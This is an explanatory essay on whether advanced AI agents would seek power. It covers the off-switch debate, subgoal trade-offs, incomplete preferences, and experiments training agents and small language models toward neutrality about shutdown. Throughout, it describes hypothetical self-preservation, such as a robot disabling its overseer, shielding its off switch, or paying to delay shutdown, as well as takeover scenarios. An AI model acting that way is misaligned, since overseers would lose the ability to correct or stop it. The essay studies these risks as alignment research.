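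Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and there is a 1% chance that the human intervenes. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button, and would do so however small the chance was. Russell argued that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

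LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He compared this to building a car without brakes. A safeguard term works in Russell's problem. If the designer subtracts 100 points for disabling the human, pressing the button leaves the robot with minus 99, so it does better by not pressing it. Any penalty greater than 0.01 points would have the same effect. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed with LeCun that designers should give such a robot priorities that put a human life above coffee.

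Zador questioned whether killing people would be the best solution even without such a term. People might retaliate, and a robot powerful enough not to fear them would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

The force field shows why a list of safeguards is hard to complete. A robot with LeCun's penalty loses 100 points for disabling the human but nothing for sealing off the switch, which still raises its expected score from 0.99 to 1. The designer can penalize that too, but the robot will look for the next option the designer forgot.

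Russell has argued more generally that an optimiser will often push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. Suppose the robot's score covers coffee, injuries to people and access to the switch, but not the carpet. It will ruin the whole carpet to deliver the coffee one second sooner, because damage to something with zero weight cannot cancel even a tiny gain. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he compared this to what economists call externalities, such as the pollution from a profit-maximising factory. He suggested that systems should be uncertain about their objectives and avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies would face strong pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough.

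LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so he wanted objectives that people could update. He pointed out that parents correct their children and legislators correct companies, and said machines should be easier to correct because engineers can modify them directly. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this example supported his side, since a very powerful system had run on the wrong objective before anyone fixed it. Bengio worried that more powerful agents would exploit errors more easily and do more damage with each one, leaving less time to fix them.

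LeCun also argued that subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior" than built-in objectives, citing orangutans, which don't try to dominate one another. This part of his argument is weaker. A subgoal matters to a planner as much as the terminal goal that depends on it, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will protect itself as much as that goal requires, and no more. Orangutans are mostly solitary, so they may have little to gain from controlling one another.

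The problem of omitted variables is much less serious for values like those that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. An agent with a general concern for other people's welfare would take the carpet into account if they cared about it, even if nobody had listed it. It is unclear whether developers can give a machine this kind of concern, and LeCun's safeguard terms are not an example of it.

### Many weak constraints

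The AI researcher Richard Loosemore proposed in 2014 that a system's motivation would be stable if it came from a very large number of weak constraints. No single constraint would control the system's behaviour, so a mistake in any one would do little harm.

Suppose a harmful plan would gain an agent 500 points. If only one rule, worth 1,000 points, counts against the plan, the agent rejects it, but a single error in that rule could remove the whole objection. If a thousand separate considerations count against the plan, each worth one point, losing fifty of them still leaves 950 points against it. An agent with this many separate considerations might reject Russell's plan for curing cancer for so many reasons that no single misunderstanding could make the plan acceptable.

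The proposal partly answers Mallah's worry about caveats, provided that the system learns its constraints and people don't have to write them down. It works best when errors in the constraints are unrelated. If a fault in training reduced each of the thousand considerations from 1 point to 0.4, they would total only 400, and the agent would adopt the plan. Weak constraints learned from the same data and training could easily share such a fault. As with Pinker's argument, the number of constraints also doesn't determine what they are about, so a thousand weak preferences about paperclips would not protect people.

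### Models with many motives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that training has already produced systems with a wide range of human motives. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sets out the usual argument for expecting AI to seek power. According to that argument, developers train a model on many tasks, and gaining power helps with a lot of them. The model generalises from this experience, so it either comes to want power or reasons about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power.

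Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for proof. He objects most of all to the hidden assumption that models pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose actions purely by their results. In his account, models first learn from a huge amount of human writing and pick up a range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from it. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

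A post on Anthropic's alignment blog explains where the personas come from. To continue a story, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want, much as an author does. In the post's example, David has to choose between helping his friend Linda with a reference and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm one. The example also limits the reassurance that Amodei offers, because a model that learns from such stories learns about David's ambition along with his friendship, and human motives often include a desire for power.

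Amodei raises two objections in his essay. The first is that models have many motives, which is close to Thorstad's point about agents with several goals. The second is that models may not choose their actions by asking which would best achieve a goal. A model might write software the way an experienced programmer does, by recognising good code and producing it. If someone explained that taking over the world would slightly raise the chance of finishing the program, the model could understand the argument and still go on writing code.

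Some critics reply that such a system wouldn't be capable enough. They argue that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, biology and war as well as in AI, and that a system that never acted on it would fail at the ambitious things people want advanced AI to do. Even if developers built a powerful system that didn't seek power, someone else could build a more powerful one that did, probably with less effort.

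The reply is hard to accept as a general claim about capability. A programming agent can be extremely useful without trying to control anything beyond its task, and many very able people see how power would help them but do little to get it. The reply is more convincing for competitive, open-ended tasks, where an agent that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Putting a person on the Moon took a great deal of deliberate reasoning from ends to means, and a system that relied only on trained habits might not manage it. But reasoning carefully about how to reach the Moon is different from accepting any means of getting there. The point about rival developers may also be correct, but it again concerns what people will build.

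### Values that favour taking power

The examples from Thorstad and Amodei show that an agent can recognise that power is useful and still have sufficient reason not to seize it. The usefulness of power therefore doesn't establish that an agent will pursue it, and predicting what the agent will do requires knowing what else it values. Those other values may not include kindness or anything else that favours people.

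Amodei gives several examples in which a model's other values or motives add to its reasons for disempowering people. A model might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals. It might have a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also like the idea of being an evil mastermind, and care more about that than about anything it could achieve as one. None of these models has a single narrow goal such as making paperclips, and the one that objects to eating animals has a serious moral concern.

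Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that defending it will require more substantive assumptions about how agents learn and what they want. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If 95 out of 100 advanced agents had values like Thorstad's, a prediction about agents in general would be wrong, but the other five might still do enormous harm.

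Amodei rejects the idea that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable, but he considers it a real risk that is not trivial to address. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Bengio suspected that the two sides disagreed partly because they differed in how much risk they would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could solve the problem of giving machines the right values, while Russell was not.

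## The view that subgoals keep one another in check

The values that stop Thorstad from robbing banks are things he cares about for their own sake. On the third view, even an agent with only one terminal goal has reasons to hold back, because its plans have many parts and taking one part to an extreme damages the rest. The factory manager who wants only boxes of paperclips still won't spend her whole budget on steel. It is less clear whether such reasons would keep her from harming people outside the factory.

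### The cake and the restaurant

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell describe a cook who wants only to bake one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Then the cook runs out to buy missing cocoa powder. Now the cook would mind very much if the oven melted just after that errand, or if eggs were broken in the rush to the supermarket. Because buying cocoa is a subgoal, the cook must do it without ruining the other things the cake needs, even though nobody stated those limits.

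The second example is a chef whose only terminal goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. A customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that future dishes might need. Other chefs are cooking at the same time, so he puts the leftover eggs where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. His subgoal of making the cake therefore also requires him to be predictable and to let his colleagues see what he is doing.

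Nearly every dish in the restaurant needs clean plates, counter space and money, so these are the kitchen's convergent subgoals. Someone who cared only about the cake might grab all the plates at the start. The chef leaves plates for his colleagues, and cleans a counter when he is the best person to do it. Wentworth and Lorell say this behavior takes no "special sauce", because it follows from the cake being a means to something else.

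These limits are weaker than rules. Arbital gives the example of a chess program that seems to protect its pawns but will sacrifice one whenever that gives it the best chance of checkmate. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay points out that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which keeps the other chefs from cooking anything until it reopens.

Another commenter suggests treating the limits as prices. An agent running thousands of projects could put an internal price on iron ore, robot hours and everything else, and let each project use only the resources that are worth more there than elsewhere. One author replied that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints either, and that prices express the same idea. This is close to Omohundro's resource balance principle. For example, an agent would not use its last six eggs in a cake if they would be worth more in tomorrow's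 omelettes.

### Where the common subgoals collide

Omohundro and Bostrom's subgoals also compete with one another, even in an agent with one terminal goal. There are at least four places where they collide:

- Gathering resources against using them. Steel in a warehouse is not paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser that only ever gathered steel would never make one.
- Self-preservation against risky success. Suppose a robot's only goal is to put out a particular fire. It has a 20% chance if it works from the street and a 70% chance if it goes inside, where the heat will destroy it. It goes inside, because it wanted to survive only in order to put out the fire.
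- Self-improvement against keeping its goals unchanged. Suppose retraining would double an agent's output of paperclips but might leave it wanting staples instead. If the chance of that is 10%, retraining multiplies its expected output of paperclips by 1.8. If the chance is 60%, expected output falls to 0.8 of what it was, so the agent leaves itself alone.
- Expansion against avoiding opposition. Suppose an agent could raise its output by half by seizing a rival's plants, but the rival might respond by shutting it down completely. With a 40% chance of that, expected output falls to 0.9 of its old level, and the agent does better to stay put. With a 10% chance, it rises to 1.35.

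In the last two collisions, the agent holds back because acting is risky, and a more capable agent can often reduce the risk. It may find a way to test a retrained copy before handing over control, or become strong enough that no rival can shut it down. It then resumes the self-improvement or expansion it had postponed. A collision can also lead the agent to seek more resources, since an agent that fears opposition has a reason to build up its defences.

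All four collisions depend on the agent treating its subgoals as means to an end, which training doesn't guarantee. The agent that came to pursue keys for their own sake no longer had a reason to stop collecting them once it had enough to open the chests.

### How long to keep acquiring

The collision between gathering and using is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent has T hours in which to make paperclips. It starts with equipment that makes one box an hour. It can spend some hours, t, acquiring more equipment before it starts production, and each of those hours adds 10% of the initial rate, or 0.1 boxes an hour. It then has T − t hours left to produce at a rate of 1 + 0.1t, so its total output is

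(T − t)(1 + 0.1t)

The best time to stop acquiring is when another hour of it would gain as many boxes as it loses. That hour would lose an hour's production at the current rate, 1 + 0.1t boxes, and gain 0.1 extra boxes in each of the T − t remaining hours. Setting the two equal gives t = T/2 − 5.

| Hours available | Best hours acquiring | Hours producing | Boxes per hour | Total boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
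| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 5.5 | 302.5 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 505 | 50.5 | 25,502.5 |

With 10 hours or fewer, the agent does best to start work at once. With 100 hours, it acquires equipment for 45 hours and then stops, even though more is available, because with another hour of acquiring it would lose about 5.5 boxes and gain about 5.5. Competition between the two subgoals therefore makes the agent stop acquiring, even without a second terminal goal.

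An agent with a longer horizon stops acquiring resources later. The agent with 1,000 hours spends eleven times as long acquiring them as the agent with 100, and the best t rises without limit as T does. The share of time spent acquiring never reaches half, but that would not protect the people whose resources the agent was taking. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible over the whole future of the universe would have an enormous T.

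Two of the formula's assumptions also favor the third view. The first is that new equipment doesn't help the agent acquire more. If each hour of acquiring added 10% of the current rate instead of the initial one, growth would compound, and the agent would do best to acquire until about ten hours before the end. That is about 90 hours out of 100, or 990 out of 1,000. The second assumption is that the agent cannot acquire and produce at the same time. A system with many copies could have some produce while others acquired more.

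### Whom the restraint protects

The main objection to the third view is that the restraint protects only what the terminal goal needs. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the chef who is so careful with the plates might be "perfectly fine screwing over" a taxi driver in another city. One commenter adds that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and that any two agents who knew they shared a goal would want to coordinate. On that reading, the chefs' good behaviour wouldn't necessarily extend to the taxi driver, who doesn't share their goal.

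The example of the factory manager and the farming family next door shows the objection most clearly. Suppose she now cares only about boxes. Seizing the field would gain her ten points' worth of output, but she would lose the food the family supplies to the staff canteen, which is worth four points to her, and she expects to lose another eight from a lawsuit. She would end up two points worse off, so she leaves the field alone. The following year, a caterer offers equally good food at the same price, and a better lawyer reduces the expected loss from the lawsuit to three points. Seizing the field would now leave her seven points better off, so she does it.

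In the first year, she would have looked to an observer just like a manager who cared about the family. But if she had counted the family's loss itself as minus thirty points, she would have refused in both years. If an agent holds back only because other people are useful to it or able to fight back, its restraint ends when they are neither.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to property law. If an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by absorbing all the matter it could reach, but fewer by trading with people and obeying the law, respecting property is not a convergent subgoal.

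Other commenters on Wentworth and Lorell say the argument fails even sooner in some situations. One says it fails in law enforcement and warfare, where the agent gains by wrecking someone else's plans. An adversary will also try to drain the agent's resources, which gives the agent a reason to acquire more of them and to become harder to predict, the opposite of the openness in the restaurant example. Another says the argument fails once any agent has a decisive advantage over the rest, because nobody else's goals can constrain it.

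Despite the objection, an agent with one terminal goal has reasons within its plan not to push any subgoal to the extreme. Some of those reasons will protect people while the agent depends on them. But these reasons are much weaker than an offsetting value, and they are weakest when the agent is most powerful.

### An agent with no terminal goal

Wentworth and Lorell reply by proposing to remove the terminal goal. A general-purpose mind already needs to handle subgoals, so they ask why it should have a different kind of goal at the top. They imagine an agent that keeps track of convergent subgoals throughout the world and tries not to "step on the toes" of any of them. People with very different aims all need things like money and energy, so an agent that kept such things available would stay out of most people's way without needing to know what each of them wanted.

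They hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or shut it down and would not try to deceive them. It would also make its behaviour predictable and easy to inspect, as the chef does with his eggs. They suggest exploring the idea in practice by training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself or other systems and seeing what happens.

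The proposal removes one source of restraint. In the calculation above, the agent stopped acquiring resources after 45 hours because it wanted boxes and needed time to make them. An agent that wants nothing for its own sake has no such reason to stop. One commenter pictures goals as points, with an arrow from each subgoal to the goal it serves. If no goal is terminal, some of the arrows must form a loop. The commenter's example is a video game in which the player kills monsters to gain experience and wants experience in order to kill monsters. If the subgoals were energy and computing power instead, the agent would gather each to get more of the other.

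A different commenter predicted a similar agent, one that would convert the universe into "batteries/black holes, computers, and robots". One of the authors answered that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with the subgoals of a wide variety of other aims. The author added that the agent might build on a large scale, but others could readily use the batteries and robots. This answer depends on the agent having a duty to keep things available to others, and the kitchen example doesn't show where that duty would come from. The chef leaves out clean plates because his colleagues will use them for the restaurant he cares about. The commenter asked whether he would get to spend the money in the agent's pocket, and if so, why.

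It also matters whose subgoals count. If the agent protects only what nearly every possible goal requires, it will protect energy, but it may not protect breathable air, which a machine making diamonds or paperclips doesn't need. If it protects whatever existing creatures need, people's air is safe, but it has to decide which creatures to include. One commenter recalled a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others saw no harm because nobody was nearby, but he worried about the squirrels and pigeons. He concluded that an agent probably still needs to care about others for some reason. If so, the agent does have an offsetting value, which is concern for other agents' ability to pursue their aims.

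A more modest version of the idea survives this criticism. Another commenter suggested that developers might still have to aim the agent at something, but with much less precision. It may be easier to specify "leave people the means to pursue their goals" than to specify everything people value. The agent would still need a way to choose between two people who wanted the same plot of land.

The agent could also keep people's plans on track by changing what they plan to do. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), groups Wentworth and Lorell's idea with proposals to minimise an AI's impact on the world. The hope is that such an AI would avoid manipulating people because changing someone's goals has large effects. Byrnes objects that good advice can have equally large effects, since even learning a fact can change what a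 person is trying to do. An agent that avoided giving such advice as well as manipulating people would not be much use as an adviser.

One commenter came to like the idea as a source of rules of thumb but still feared that an agent bound by such constraints would be paralysed, because almost anything it did would interfere with somebody. A typical corrigible agent can avoid this by asking its principal, the person or group it serves, but an agent with no terminal goal doesn't necessarily have a principal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose almost the opposite, an agent whose single overriding aim is to empower designated human principals. That agent would know whom to ask, but how it treated everyone else would depend heavily on what its principals wanted.

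Either design would still have to survive training. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which defends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's pessimism, describes corrigibility as an especially difficult goal to train into an AI, and says it gets harder as the AI gets smarter. People want corrigibility as a safety net for new situations and levels of capability, so it has to hold in conditions that training didn't cover. Competition between agents might favour part of what Wentworth and Lorell describe. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that agents are more likely to survive and spread if their goals lead directly to greater intelligence and to keeping options open. But an agent can keep its own options open without keeping anyone else's open, and the essay accepts that this kind of selection offers "no guarantee of human compatibility".

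## The view that an agent without a single ranking of its goals holds back

An agent can have several terminal goals without a fixed way to weigh them against each other. On the fourth view, such an agent will often stick with the status quo, because most large gains would set back at least one of its goals, and its values don't determine whether the gain is worth the setback. People who hold this view don't assume completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

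### Preferences with gaps

An agent has incomplete preferences if there are pairs of options that it neither ranks nor judges equally good. A small improvement to one option can distinguish this from judging them equal. Suppose the factory manager can't decide between a new machine and a gift to the orchestra. If she thought them exactly equal, a £10 discount on the machine would lead her to choose it. If she still can't decide after the discount, she has no ranking of the two.

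In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) call such preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life. They object that standard decision theory treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. He showed that some utility function still agrees with every preference the agent has, but that this function also ranks pairs the agent doesn't. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided these extra rankings by using a set of utility functions instead of one. In their account, the agent considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

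Suppose the manager has one utility function for boxes and another for the orchestra, and her present situation scores (5, 5). A change to (6, 5) is an improvement, because she gets more boxes and the orchestra loses nothing. A change to (50, 4) is neither better nor worse, because her two scales have no common unit, so she has no basis for saying that 45 points for boxes outweigh one point for the orchestra. If the scales had a common unit, she could add the scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the total would rise from 10 to 54.

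If she makes a change only when none of her goals loses by it, she will refuse (50, 4) and even (5,000,000, 4). The fourth view predicts this inaction, but it depends on this extra rule. Dubra and his colleagues describe which options an agent ranks, but not how it chooses between two options it doesn't rank.

### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth modeled this rule in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that changes something only if every member agrees. One member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and will trade either of those for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or mushrooms for pepperoni. An agent that was indifferent between the two would make either swap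 if it were free.

Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. Some preferences need more members than others. His main real-world example was a financial market, where traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off, so the market as a whole never decides to move wealth from one trader to another. He also suggested that people might work roughly like this. One commenter thought that a part of the mind would have a veto only over decisions it was strong enough to block.

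An offsetting value restrains an agent much more if it works as a veto than if it only contributes to a sum. If the manager's concern for the family worked as a veto, no export contract would be large enough to make her evict them, so Thorstad's rapid swamping couldn't happen to her.

The veto has no effect when no member loses. Suppose the field across the road is empty, and the profits from it would pay for both steel and concerts. She takes it because it serves her goals for both boxes and music. An agent whose goals merely compete for resources will usually seek more of them, much as the first view predicts.

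The committee also keeps whatever it starts with. If the manager had already seized the family's field, her goal of producing boxes would veto giving it back. An agent like this is safe for others if it begins with little power, but vetoes won't make it give up power it already has. And if it has to choose between two new situations and can't stay where it is, the rule doesn't determine which one it picks.

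### The money pump

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent, one trade at a time, to a result it likes less than what it started with. Suppose the manager could have any of three arrangements, again scored for boxes and then for the orchestra:

- A+ scores (6, 4).
- A scores (5, 4).
- B scores (4, 6).

An agent might prefer A+ to A but not rank B against either. She starts with A+, and someone offers to trade her B for it. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A for B, and she may accept again. She now has A, which is worse than the A+ she gave up. The trader could sell A+ back to her for a fee and start again, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

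A committee with vetoes avoids the pump, because the member that favours boxes blocks the first trade. But the same trades in reverse are a problem for it. If it starts with A and is offered B and then A+, accepting both trades would give it more boxes without harming the orchestra. The committee would lose one point of boxes by trading A for B, so it vetoes that trade and never reaches A+. It keeps what it had but misses a gain that no member would object to.

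The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the pump by remembering what it has turned down. Under his rule, the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it gave up earlier. The manager may still trade A+ for B. But if someone then offers her A, she refuses because she ranks it below the A+ she gave up. She keeps B, which she doesn't rank below A+.

An agent can avoid the missed gain by looking ahead. If the manager has A and knows that both offers are coming, she can compare whole plans. Taking B and then A+ is better than keeping A, so she won't keep A. Sami Petersen proved a general result of this kind in 2023. If an agent rules out every plan it ranks below another available plan, and sticks to this as it makes its choices, it never ends up with a result it ranks below one it could foreseeably have got.

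This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it undermines the prediction that the agent will hold back. Under Thornley's rule, the manager avoids only options worse than something she has given up, so she may trade (5, 5) for (50, 4). She may then accept (95, 3), (140, 2), (185, 1) and finally (230, 0). Each gives her more boxes than everything before it, so none is worse than anything she turned down. She would have given up the orchestra completely without breaking the rule. The vetoes that make an agent with incomplete preferences refuse large gains also make it miss gains that would advance all its goals.

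### An agreement to drop the vetoes

Wentworth later rejected his 2019 argument. Soares persuaded him that members of a committee would do better by giving up some of their vetoes in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell developed the point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Suppose the manager expects a long series of offers of two kinds. One kind is worth 10 points to her goal for boxes and costs the orchestra 1. The other is worth 10 points to the orchestra and costs 1 point of boxes. The two are equally likely. With vetoes in place she refuses every offer and gains nothing. If her two goals could sign a contract to accept them all, each would expect

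0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5

points per offer. Each goal still loses by half of the individual trades, but both do better from the arrangement as a whole. Once the contract is in force, she accepts the same trades as someone who had always added the two scores.

If 95% of the offers favour boxes, accepting every offer gives an expected gain of 9.45 points per offer for boxes but an expected loss of 0.45 for the orchestra. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide part of the contract. The manager could always accept the rare offers that favour the orchestra, and toss a coin once, at the start, to decide whether she will also accept those that favour boxes. Before the toss, the expected gain per offer is then 4.70 points for boxes and 0.025 for the orchestra.

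Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any case where an agent prefers B to A but ranks neither against a third option, C. The committee's members can agree to allow some moves from A to C and some from C to B. With the right probabilities, C comes up as often as before and B partly replaces A, which every member counts as an improvement. If an agent has no such trio of options, a single utility function can describe it. They conclude that a committee has a reason to keep making agreements until it behaves like an agent with one utility function. They present this as an intuitive argument and hope someone will make it rigorous.

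The agreement has to be binding on both goals, because whichever way the coin lands, one of them would then do better under the old vetoes. In the lopsided example, if the coin lands heads, the manager accepts every offer and the orchestra loses 0.45 points per offer. If it lands tails, she accepts only the offers that favour the orchestra, and boxes lose 0.05.

The members also need similar beliefs about the future. Suppose one person cared about boxes and another about the orchestra. If the second believed that 95% of offers would favour boxes, that person would turn down a simple contract to accept every offer, even if the first was sure the offers would be balanced. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the members might still make a deal possible. They also point out that in their model the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.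 That makes sense if the foresight comes from elsewhere, such as from a designer or a training process that favours systems that don't miss gains.

The argument is weakest when an offsetting value gets nothing in return for giving up its veto. Suppose the committee's second member cares about the farming family rather than the orchestra, and every offer adds 10 points of boxes and harms the family by 1 point. This member has no reason to sign a contract that drops its veto, because it would only lose. If some offers helped the family, the member might accept some harm from others in exchange. A member that cared about farming families in general might also agree to this family's eviction if enough others benefited. Agreements are therefore most likely to remove vetoes between goals that can take turns gaining, such as boxes and music.

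Markets give some evidence about how often members reach such agreements. If they always did, we should be able to describe a market as a single trader with one utility function. Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists think most real markets can't be described this way. They see this as a business opportunity for anyone who can arrange the missing contracts, but it also suggests that vetoes can last a long time when agreements are hard to arrange. Binding agreements might be much easier to make between the parts of a single machine than between separate traders.

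Thornley disputed the conclusion in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He accepted that an agent will miss gains if it considers only the next trade and vetoes any trade that is a loss under any of its utility functions, but he objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only that decision rule. For the two equally likely kinds of offer, his own approach rules out refusing everything, which gives (0, 0), because accepting everything gives (4.5, 4.5). It doesn't rule out accepting only the offers that favour boxes, which gives (5, −0.5) and ranks neither above nor below either of those plans.

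An agent can keep its incomplete preferences without passing up obvious gains. But Thornley, Wentworth and Lorell all expect a capable agent to stop refusing every offer when it can see that a policy of accepting them would serve all its goals. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on incomplete preferences to keep an agent passive in general.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences for the narrower purpose of stopping an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either to keep running or to stop. It could be exactly indifferent, but then a slight improvement in what it could achieve by running longer would make it prefer to keep running. Thornley therefore proposes leaving a gap in the agent's preferences, so that it has no preference between running longer and stopping even after a small improvement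 to one of them.

He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from when the agent starts until it shuts down. Suppose an agent can write a report that scores 3 or 5 if it stops after 50,000 steps, and one that scores 7 or 9 if it stops after 100,000. An agent that satisfies POST prefers a score of 5 to 3 and a score of 9 to 7. It has no preference between any short trajectory and any long one, so it doesn't prefer the long report that scores 9 to the short one that scores 5.

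*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent in the example should therefore pick a length of time at random and then write the best report it can in that time.

Thornley and colleagues consider the objection that an agent may be unsafe if it decides at random whether to extend its life. They reply that outside training, agents rarely choose exactly when they will stop. They choose between actions that make early or late shutdown more likely, and those actions usually require giving something up. Thornley argues that an agent that satisfies POST would be neutral, meaning it would never give anything up to shift probability from one lifespan to another. If it did, it would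 be like someone who settles a question by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased.

For example, suppose an agent has a 65% chance of stopping early with work that scores 3 and a 35% chance of stopping late with work that scores 9. Its expected score is 5.1. If it takes time to write a script that manages its running time, its chance of stopping early falls to 25%, but its work will score only 1 if it stops early and 7 if it stops late. The expected score rises to 5.5, so an agent that maximised it would write the script. A neutral agent would not, because the script makes its work two points worse whether it stops early or late. In terms of the committee, each possible length has one member, and the script makes both members worse off.

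The argument from POST to neutrality needs further assumptions, including that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up. If an agent could disable its off switch without giving anything up, neutrality wouldn't determine whether it should. Thornley and colleagues consider these assumptions plausible for advanced agents, but they call the argument somewhat speculative.

### Training an agent to leave the gap

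Developers usually train an agent with a reward, a single number at each step that depends on the current situation and the agent's action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that such rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Omohundro's robot that plays chess and checkers shows why. Suppose its designer wants it to do as well as possible at whichever game it is doing worse at. Two hours of each game should then be better than four hours of either. But if each hour of a game earns a fixed reward, the rewards simply add up, and balance earns nothing extra.

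The result limits what a designer can specify with an ordinary reward, so developers who want an agent to handle several objectives without adding them up will often need a different method. Skalse and Abate outline some. The result doesn't show that a system trained on an ordinary reward will end up with a single goal, because training may produce aims that the reward didn't specify.

Thornley's project has a similar difficulty. An ordinary reward gives every trajectory a total, so it ranks the best long trajectory against the best short one. Thornley and colleagues instead had the agent play many rounds in the same setting, and each time it repeated a trajectory length, they lowered the reward for that length relative to the others. With two lengths, after ten short rounds in a row, another short round earns 0.59 times the usual reward and a long round earns 1.69 times. The agent can't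 tell which round it is in, so it can't plan to alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then performing as well as possible in the time available.

They tested this on simple agents that move around a grid collecting coins. In their main example, a round ends after four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short round is worth 2, and the best in a long round is worth 3. They trained ten agents on an ordinary reward and ten on the new one, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for one that chooses each length half the time. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins an agent collected for the length it chose.

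The agents with the ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. Those with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. The method also tolerated some error in judging how much the agent could earn at each length. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when the coin in one kind of round was worth ten times as much as the coin in the other, or a tenth as much.

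Agents this simple have no concept of shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks, including language models. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their results for language models, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and the options in random order. They report the new results in the paper's October 2026 revision.

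The training questions described a task and let the model choose when it would stop and how good its work would be. On new tasks, models trained on an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06 for neutrality, while models trained on the new reward scored between 0.65 and 0.88. Nearly all of the latter still chose the better work for whichever stopping time they picked.

Cullen and colleagues then gave the models choices that had not appeared in training, like the one about the running-time script. The table shows how often models paid to make later shutdown more likely. In the small-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

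| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved all four models in the intended direction, but none came close to being neutral. A neutral model would never pay, and on the main test each model still paid in at least about two thirds of its answers. These were also small models answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, which is far from testing an agent that could copy itself to another server.

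Still, added randomness alone does not explain the change. Random answering would pull a model towards 50%, but Qwen3-14B fell from 71% to 45% on the small-gain test. The models trained on the new reward also still chose to make later shutdown more likely at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work at one length and did not harm it at the other, so they had not simply learned to avoid anything that affected shutdown.

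### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

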